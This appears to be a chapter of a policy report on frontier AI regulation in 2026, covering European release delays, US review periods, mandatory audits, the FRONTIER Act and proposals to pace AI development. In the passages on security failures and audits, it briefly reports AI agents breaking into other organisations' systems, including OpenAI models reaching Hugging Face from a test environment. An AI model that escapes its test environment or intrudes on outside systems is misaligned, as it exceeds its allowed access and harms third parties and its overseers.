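The survey's answers about delay are more useful than its estimate of losses. Nearly 60% of small developers in Europe said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% in the United States, which has no comparable federal AI law (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The gap of about 14 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60% figure. In The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 17% of firms said that regulation significantly hindered or completely blocked their use of AI, and 20% reported no effect.

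### The GovAI study of late releases

The best measurement of late releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper by John Lidiard and three colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They checked whether each of 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026 reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never.

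Of the 375 models, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places, since the two percentages add up to about 67 cases. Meta had the highest rates, at roughly 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Few of these cases kept Europeans from the best model available. GovAI checked the releases against a capability ranking by Epoch AI and found that the UK never waited for the top model. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the web app there 71 days late. European developers could still build products on the model from the first day because Anthropic opened its API everywhere at once.

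The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The count of 56 may be a little high, because the sources include companies' own explanations and a company has some reason to blame a regulator for a product that isn't ready.

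Among regulations, data protection law was the main cause of delays, especially where it restricts training on personal data. The relevant EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU. Models that handle images, sound or video seemed to face more obstacles than those that handle only text. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than the UK because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

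In May 2024, for example, Meta sent more than two billion notices telling Europeans that it would train AI on their public posts unless they objected. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Meta had to pause the plan when Ireland's data protection regulator said it broke the GDPR.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had caused a delay. In 2024 some press reports linked the late European launch of an OpenAI voice feature to the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions. But that ban covers only workplaces and schools, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out, and OpenAI launched the feature across the EU that October. Competition law has probably caused some delays outside the study's sample. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it postponed its Siri AI in the EU, according to Euronews (2026).

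These results do not rule out delays from the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the European Commission could not enforce them until two months after the study ended. GovAI's researchers cautioned that enforcement might create barriers later (Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). Still, nearly all the measured regulatory delay in Europe came from privacy law, so that delay is weak evidence against rules on hacking tests or the theft of weights.

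Late releases also became less common. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have built better legal teams by then, and regulators had clarified how the privacy rules applied. The count leaves out models, such as Claude Mythos, that companies gave only to selected users. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation is.

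A company leaving a market for good would be more serious than a delay. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that AI developers might leave the UK if it imposed requirements that they did not already meet elsewhere. This prediction is reasonable for a medium-sized market acting alone. Copying requirements that companies already meet in the EU or California would be less risky.

### A 30-day review and Google's four releases

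Public evidence of delay in the United States comes mainly from two cases in June 2026. An export control directive kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners on June 26 and released it more widely in July, so most customers waited between five days and five weeks. Neither case involved the June order's 30-day review, because that review had not started.

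A hypothetical example shows how a full 30-day review could affect a company that releases models often. In the autumn of 2026, Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, listed by the software developer Simon Willison as Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon. Suppose four such models are ready on days 0, 16, 32 and 48, and the government reviews each for the full 30 days.

| How the review works | Delay for each model, in days | Average delay |
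|---|---|---|
| One model at a time, starting when the model is ready | 30, 44, 58, 72 | 51 |
| All models at once, starting when each is ready | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 |
| All at once, starting 20 days before each is ready | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| The same, with the second and fourth models exempt | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 5 |

If each review takes 30 days and testers take one model at a time, each model waits 14 days longer than the one before. If they have enough staff to review several models at once, every release moves back by 30 days, but the company still releases a model every 16 days. A 14-day review would delay every model by 14 days but prevent a queue even if testers took one model at a time, because they would finish each model before the next was ready.

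Starting the government's review early reduces delay the most. A company spends the last few weeks before a release on its own tests, safeguards and customer support, and the government can test the model during the same period. If those preparations take 30 days or more, the review adds no delay. However, the company may keep training the model after handing it over, so testers would need to check the final version briefly.

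Exempting minor updates also makes sense, since companies release many of them. In August, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after its previous Flash model (Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026)). But it is hard to decide which updates are minor. A general index of AI ability can miss a large gain in hacking ability, so a small difference in scores, such as Neon's 61 and Carbon's 60, doesn't show that an update is minor. In the British tests, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished one simulated attack twice as often as the earlier version.

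A short hacking test would be a safer basis for an exemption than a model's name or its general score. Testers who already had a network like AISI's Zero Energy could screen an update in a day or two.

Waiting is likely to cost a frontier developer much more than paperwork. Under the assumptions that put the cost of a two-week delay for Anthropic at $129 million, a 30-day delay would cost about $277 million and a 10-day delay about $92 million. Even the 10-day delay would cost more than fifty times The Future Society's estimate for evaluating and documenting a large model. A government that wants to lighten the burden should therefore focus on shortening delays before reducing paperwork.

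Companies also miss their own deadlines. Google's chief executive said the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would be released in June 2026, but it was still not out in early September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that Google was struggling to catch up. By then, the delay was more than twice the maximum review period under the June order.

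### Effects on research

A late release does not necessarily slow work on the next model, because the developer can keep training and can use the finished model internally while it waits. The June order does not restrict training or internal use, and China's filing requirement applies only when a service opens to the public. The EU's code of practice can also restrict development, since a company that signs it should not continue developing a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

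A review could still slow research because the company earns less money to spend on computing power, learns less from users, and may have to take its best researchers off the next model to answer testers' questions. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate adviser, called testing before release a "reasonable idea" but warned that slow reviews could greatly harm innovation and the speed of development (Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Her warning is a forecast, and the harm would depend on how long reviews take.

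The most direct request to slow research was one the National Security Agency reportedly made about cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause, so even this case gives no measure of delay.

### Competition with China

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of the draft order on government testing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Attendance may also have been a reason. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several technology chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

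Trump's argument holds only if the United States has a lead that a delay could use up, the rule causes a delay long enough to matter, and Chinese developers are free of similar limits.

Epoch AI estimates that the lead has averaged seven months, or about 213 days, since 2023. The draft's 90 days are 42% of that lead, the signed order's 30 days are 14%, and the 14 days that some in the industry wanted are 7%. Trump's worry would therefore have been fairly reasonable if the draft had required a 90-day wait, but the draft was voluntary and 90 days was a maximum. His worry is much less reasonable for the order he signed twelve days later.

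These percentages also do not accumulate from one model to the next. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the lead in public releases falls from 213 days to 183 and stays there. The lead keeps shrinking only if the reviews also slow research, or if a queue builds up as in the Google example.

A country's lead in public releases is also different from its lead in capability. During a review, the developer and the government both have the model, while Chinese companies do not. If Anthropic's accusations are right, some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, and a later release delays this copying. American hospitals and businesses lose productivity or better defences while they wait, but China does not gain the model.

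Chinese developers also face limits, such as domestic content assessments and American chip controls. But none of these limits makes them wait for a hacking test, so a long American review would still put American companies at a disadvantage. As in the testing game, the size of that disadvantage depends on how easily customers can switch.

The argument also leaves out how the government uses the time. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) accepts the goal of staying ahead of China but denies that the lead is secure, and it calls for money for federal programmes and proper tools for testing models. A thirty-day delay may be worthwhile if testers find a serious flaw, but it is wasted if the model just sits in a queue.

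### Delays caused by security failures

Poor security can also slow development. Every customer lost access to Anthropic's best models for 18 days because of fears about misuse. That was longer than the review some in the industry wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Theft could shorten the American lead by far more than the rules would. If China stole the best American model, most of a seven-month lead could disappear at once. If the whole lead disappeared, a security rule that delayed one model by 30 days would break even if it cut the chance of theft by about 14 percentage points, since 14% of 213 days is about 30. The true threshold is probably higher, because China would still need enough chips to run the stolen model. The calculation supports only rules that protect weights, since a hacking test before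 release does little to prevent theft.

The evidence on public trust is mixed. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair called an urgent meeting of bank executives to warn them about Claude Mythos. About a month later, an administration that had promised to undo Biden's AI rules was ready to sign a testing order. Alarm about security can evidently lead even politicians who dislike regulation to support it. But customers did not leave the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when it disclosed its first intrusions was twelve times that of a year earlier.

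The Carnegie report on California's law predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious as AI improves, which would strengthen the case for prevention. But a particular rule may not prevent them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review that began shortly before release could have come too late. A rule on isolating test environments would have addressed the cause more directly, and a company could probably follow it without postponing a release.

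## Proposals for mandatory audits and limits on pace

Outsiders can rarely spot a weakness inside an AI company, such as a badly isolated test environment, before it does damage. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore require companies to let auditors in, and some would also limit how quickly a company can use a new model to build the next one.

Six companies agreed under the accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from January. To make the accord's audits mandatory nationwide, Congress would have to decide which companies need an audit, what standard the auditor applies, who chooses and pays the auditor, who reads the findings, and what happens to a company that fails.

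### What an auditor would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed design. Their auditor would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent pursuing the wrong goal
- failures of information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social harm, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

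For each of them, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A company with a weak safety framework could therefore pass the Illinois audit and still do badly under this design. But best practice is an unreliable standard while experts disagree about how to test for some of the risks.

The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. This matters because a model can cause harm even if no customer has ever used it. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's released products would have had no reason to look at the environment from which its models reached Hugging Face.

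An audit this broad needs a lot of access. Brundage and colleagues list the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material the company cannot share directly, although the auditor would have to trust the summary. METR's review of Anthropic showed that such access can change an assessor's view.

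### Levels of assurance and independence

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers generally. They propose Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's own claims and assesses risks across the company. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

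Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4. A law passed in 2027 could therefore require auditors to investigate thoroughly, but a clean report would not rule out that a determined company had hidden something.

A yearly report would also go out of date quickly. An audit finished before Google released the first of its Gemini 4 models would have been little help in judging the fourth, which came out less than two months after the first. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals and monitor the rest automatically. They would also review the company again after a major release or a serious incident.

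Independence is harder to secure when the company pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want other ways of paying auditors and a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would probably gain business from mandatory audits, so the amount of auditing they recommend deserves close scrutiny, though their rules on conflicts of interest would also bind their employers.

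### Compliance audits, licensed verifiers and legal protection

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require two kinds of check. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that they developed the bill from one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

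The bill would require large developers to hire a third party each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. The government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a vague one would not be enough. The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and could access unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

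"Adequate" means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard goes well beyond checking whether a company has kept its commitments, but it leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement. A verifier who expects AI to cure major diseases could accept a great deal of risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would guard against lenient verifiers mainly by threatening their licences. The department would revoke a licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out, which gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

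Only a handful of companies would need a verifier, however, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. The bill bars financial ties between a developer and its yearly auditor, other than the fee, and requires licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Congress's auditor would report each year on whether the verifiers were in fact independent.

Another approach is to reward companies that pass an audit. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have given developers with a certificate from an approved private body a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This could encourage companies to seek audits without a mandate, but it could also weaken their incentive to take care.

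Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident that it would have to pay for, which is an expected cost of $50 million. A $20 million precaution that halves the chance saves the developer $25 million, so it is worthwhile. If a certificate removed all liability, the precaution would save the developer nothing, and the developer would take it only if the certifier insisted. With these numbers, the precaution stops being worthwhile once the certificate removes more than a fifth of the liability. Strong legal protection is therefore safe only if the certifier is very good, and audits at the higher levels do not exist yet.

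Brundage and colleagues recommend the narrower step of legally protecting auditors and researchers who test systems in good faith. The protection would apply only to testers who follow established practice, and Brundage and colleagues do not want it to leave anyone without a remedy.

### The federal bills of 2026

On September 29, the day six companies signed the accord, a Republican senator's objection blocked Democratic Senator Mark Warner's bill to make safety reviews mandatory. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner did not intend to drop the bill.

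An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA their models' weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that the agency would then only share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". Developers would not have to fix any flaws the agency found. Sharing the weights would also create another place from which someone could steal them.

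A separate bipartisan group of senators was working on a broader draft. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This resembles California's vetoed SB 1047. The senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026), and by the end of September they were unsure they could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

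| | Secure A.I. Development Act | Bipartisan Senate draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Warner | Senators from both parties | Obernolte and Trahan |
| Trigger | A model with dangerous capabilities, or one that someone could modify to have them | Catastrophic risk from leading AI companies' models | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
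| Main duty | Register the model and give the NSA access | Take reasonable care | Publish and follow a safety framework, with outside checks |
| Enforcer | Federal government, with the NSA as tester | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available | Government could block the model | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
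| Status | Introduced, not passed | Talks stalled in September | Introduced in July, not passed |

Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would fine a company for each day of a violation, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Wilfully defying an order would be a crime. The $10 million daily fine is slightly more than the $9.2 million a day that a delay might cost Anthropic on the earlier assumptions, so even a company that cared only about money would have reason to obey.

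Emergency orders would become the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model on those grounds. That might have prevented the export control directive that took Anthropic's best models offline in June, but officials could have tried to justify it on other grounds.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called AI a top priority (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

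In October, two Democrats had already proposed going further than the bipartisan bills. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for addressing catastrophic risks. The House draft would take the opposite approach to giving certified companies legal protection.

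President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected vetoes and thought a bipartisan bill unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans had seen how inaction had hurt them. The elections have made hearings and ambitious bills very likely, but a binding federal law still needs either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

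### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's memo

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down so that precautions could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes five elements:

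- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
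- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Government would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training goes further than anything now in force in the United States. "Unacceptable" risk also seems easier for the government to show than the "imminent" risk in the FRONTIER Act. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, which is understandable after June.

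VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

- W is the length of the wait in days.
- s is how many times faster the company's research goes with the new model than with the old one.

Researchers work at the old speed during the wait of W days, and the formula gives the extra time they need to catch up. It assumes the next model takes longer than W to build. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 20. If it makes research three times as fast, the delays are 60 and 40 days.

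The wait therefore slows development only slightly while people do most of the research, and more as AI takes over. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Even if a model could design and train its successor overnight, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger a wait. It would also be hard to keep a new model away from research altogether, because even a model that only writes product code frees engineers to work on the next model.

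Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. With research 1.5 times as fast, the 14-day wait would delay a model by less than five days, so the postponement was a much bigger sacrifice. Both measures are voluntary, and Amodei himself argued that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

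OpenAI's proposal came out on the same day, November 30. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen don't mention an enforcer or penalty in their account of the memo. To stop a training run, a regulator would also need a more certain measure of capability than METR had for Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

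### The employees' letter

Pacing had support inside the companies before either essay appeared. On July 28, staff at frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about automated AI development, or the use of AI to build AI. The letter had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total passed 1,200 within a day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed (Willison, 2026).

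The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Thezvi argues that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate later unless they lay the groundwork now.

Employees are asking for government help with something their employers could do themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the reason in its title, which is that the companies face the same dilemma as in the testing game. Antitrust law may also make companies wary of agreeing on a pace without the government.

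### What verification between countries would require

An American law could deal with the problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A limit on pace would need inspectors who could find what a country had left out, because the hotline passes on only what each side chooses to report.

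Large training runs are easier to find. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. At 1.4–2 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 45–64 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records could probably reveal a site of that size, and inspectors could then count the chips.

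Counting would work only if inspectors knew roughly how many chips the country had. SemiAnalysis believes that restricted chips drawing more than twenty times the power needed for one such training run have reached China. If so, a count based on legal sales would miss enough chips for many secret runs.

Automated research would be much harder to detect. Thousands of agents running experiments use chips much as a chatbot answering customers does, and a company can spread the agents over many data centres. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had done. They might check those records by rerunning a random sample of the work, but would have to do so without learning the other side's secrets. They would also need to lower the limit on training runs over time, as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

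Amodei wants international coordination on safety, strict export controls and a block on China's access to foreign data centres. These aims are compatible, since rivals have often agreed to arms control. But inspections in China would need the consent of the government that the restrictions are meant to hold back, and Chinese officials have already objected to alleged tracking features in Nvidia's chips.

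### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen). In September he had suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

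Ordinary start-ups fall far below the thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions. The Act would require a yearly audit only if a developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The requirement for a licensed verifier would apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The cost of an audit could still burden a well-funded challenger. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. A developer just above the lower threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add 1.5% to its spending. But the developer might earn only about $17 million a year, and the audit would take 30% of that. For Anthropic, with revenue of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, the same audit would cost less than 0.01% of revenue. Sacks is right that fixed costs favour the largest companies,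 though the rivals at a disadvantage here are companies that can raise a billion dollars.

His point about custom models has some force because the bill's definitions count computing operations from the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning. A small firm that fine-tuned someone else's 10^26-operation open model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer and have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computing power that each firm used itself.

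The charge better fits the Secure A.I. Development Act, which applies to any sufficiently capable model, whatever the size of the company. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day would come to $36.5 million over a year and bankrupt most start-ups, while Anthropic earns $100,000 in under a minute. There is still a good security reason to cover small developers, because criminals can misuse a dangerous model regardless of who made it. Lower fines for small firms would remove much of the unfairness while still covering them.

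Large companies would benefit from federal rules. A careful company would be less likely to lose customers to a rival that skips tests, and a defined process would protect it from sudden orders like the one in June. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on distillation, copying a model through its answers, which would protect both its products and its country's lead. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, though Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them.

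The waiting period fits the theory of capture poorly, because it would bind whichever company had just built a much more capable model, and its competitors could use the time to catch up.

Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) objects instead that big business does not need to capture these rules because it is their "father". EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) supports this, reporting that Anthropic staff drafted legislative language after some congressional offices asked for it. Amodei said that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a proposal that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would leave the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to stop a model.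 A threshold that high would probably miss an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, so lawmakers have good reason to get drafting help from people who do not work for the companies.

### The opposite charge

Many safety advocates worry more that companies will accept a weak federal law to avoid state laws than that a federal law will be too strict. On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards, and they wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

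The FRONTIER Act would block state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But it is stronger than California's law in most respects. Companies would have to report theft of model weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been reportable. They would also face audits, daily fines and emergency orders, none of which California has.

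The bill's larger drawback would come later, because states could no longer add to these rules. It would probably block California's recent plan for baseline safety standards. Commerce officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them, even if cheaper models became dangerous. A federal department could also enforce the law weakly, although state attorneys general could still bring cases under it.

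The companies' public positions only partly fit the charge. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law in August. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The phrase "in most areas" leaves room for federal preemption in the areas that matter most to a developer, so a list of the exceptions would be more informative than the general principle.

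When the federal rules take effect could matter as much as what they require. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the minimum requirements and gives developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill voided state laws as soon as the president signed it, companies could go for months with fewer duties than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state law in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.
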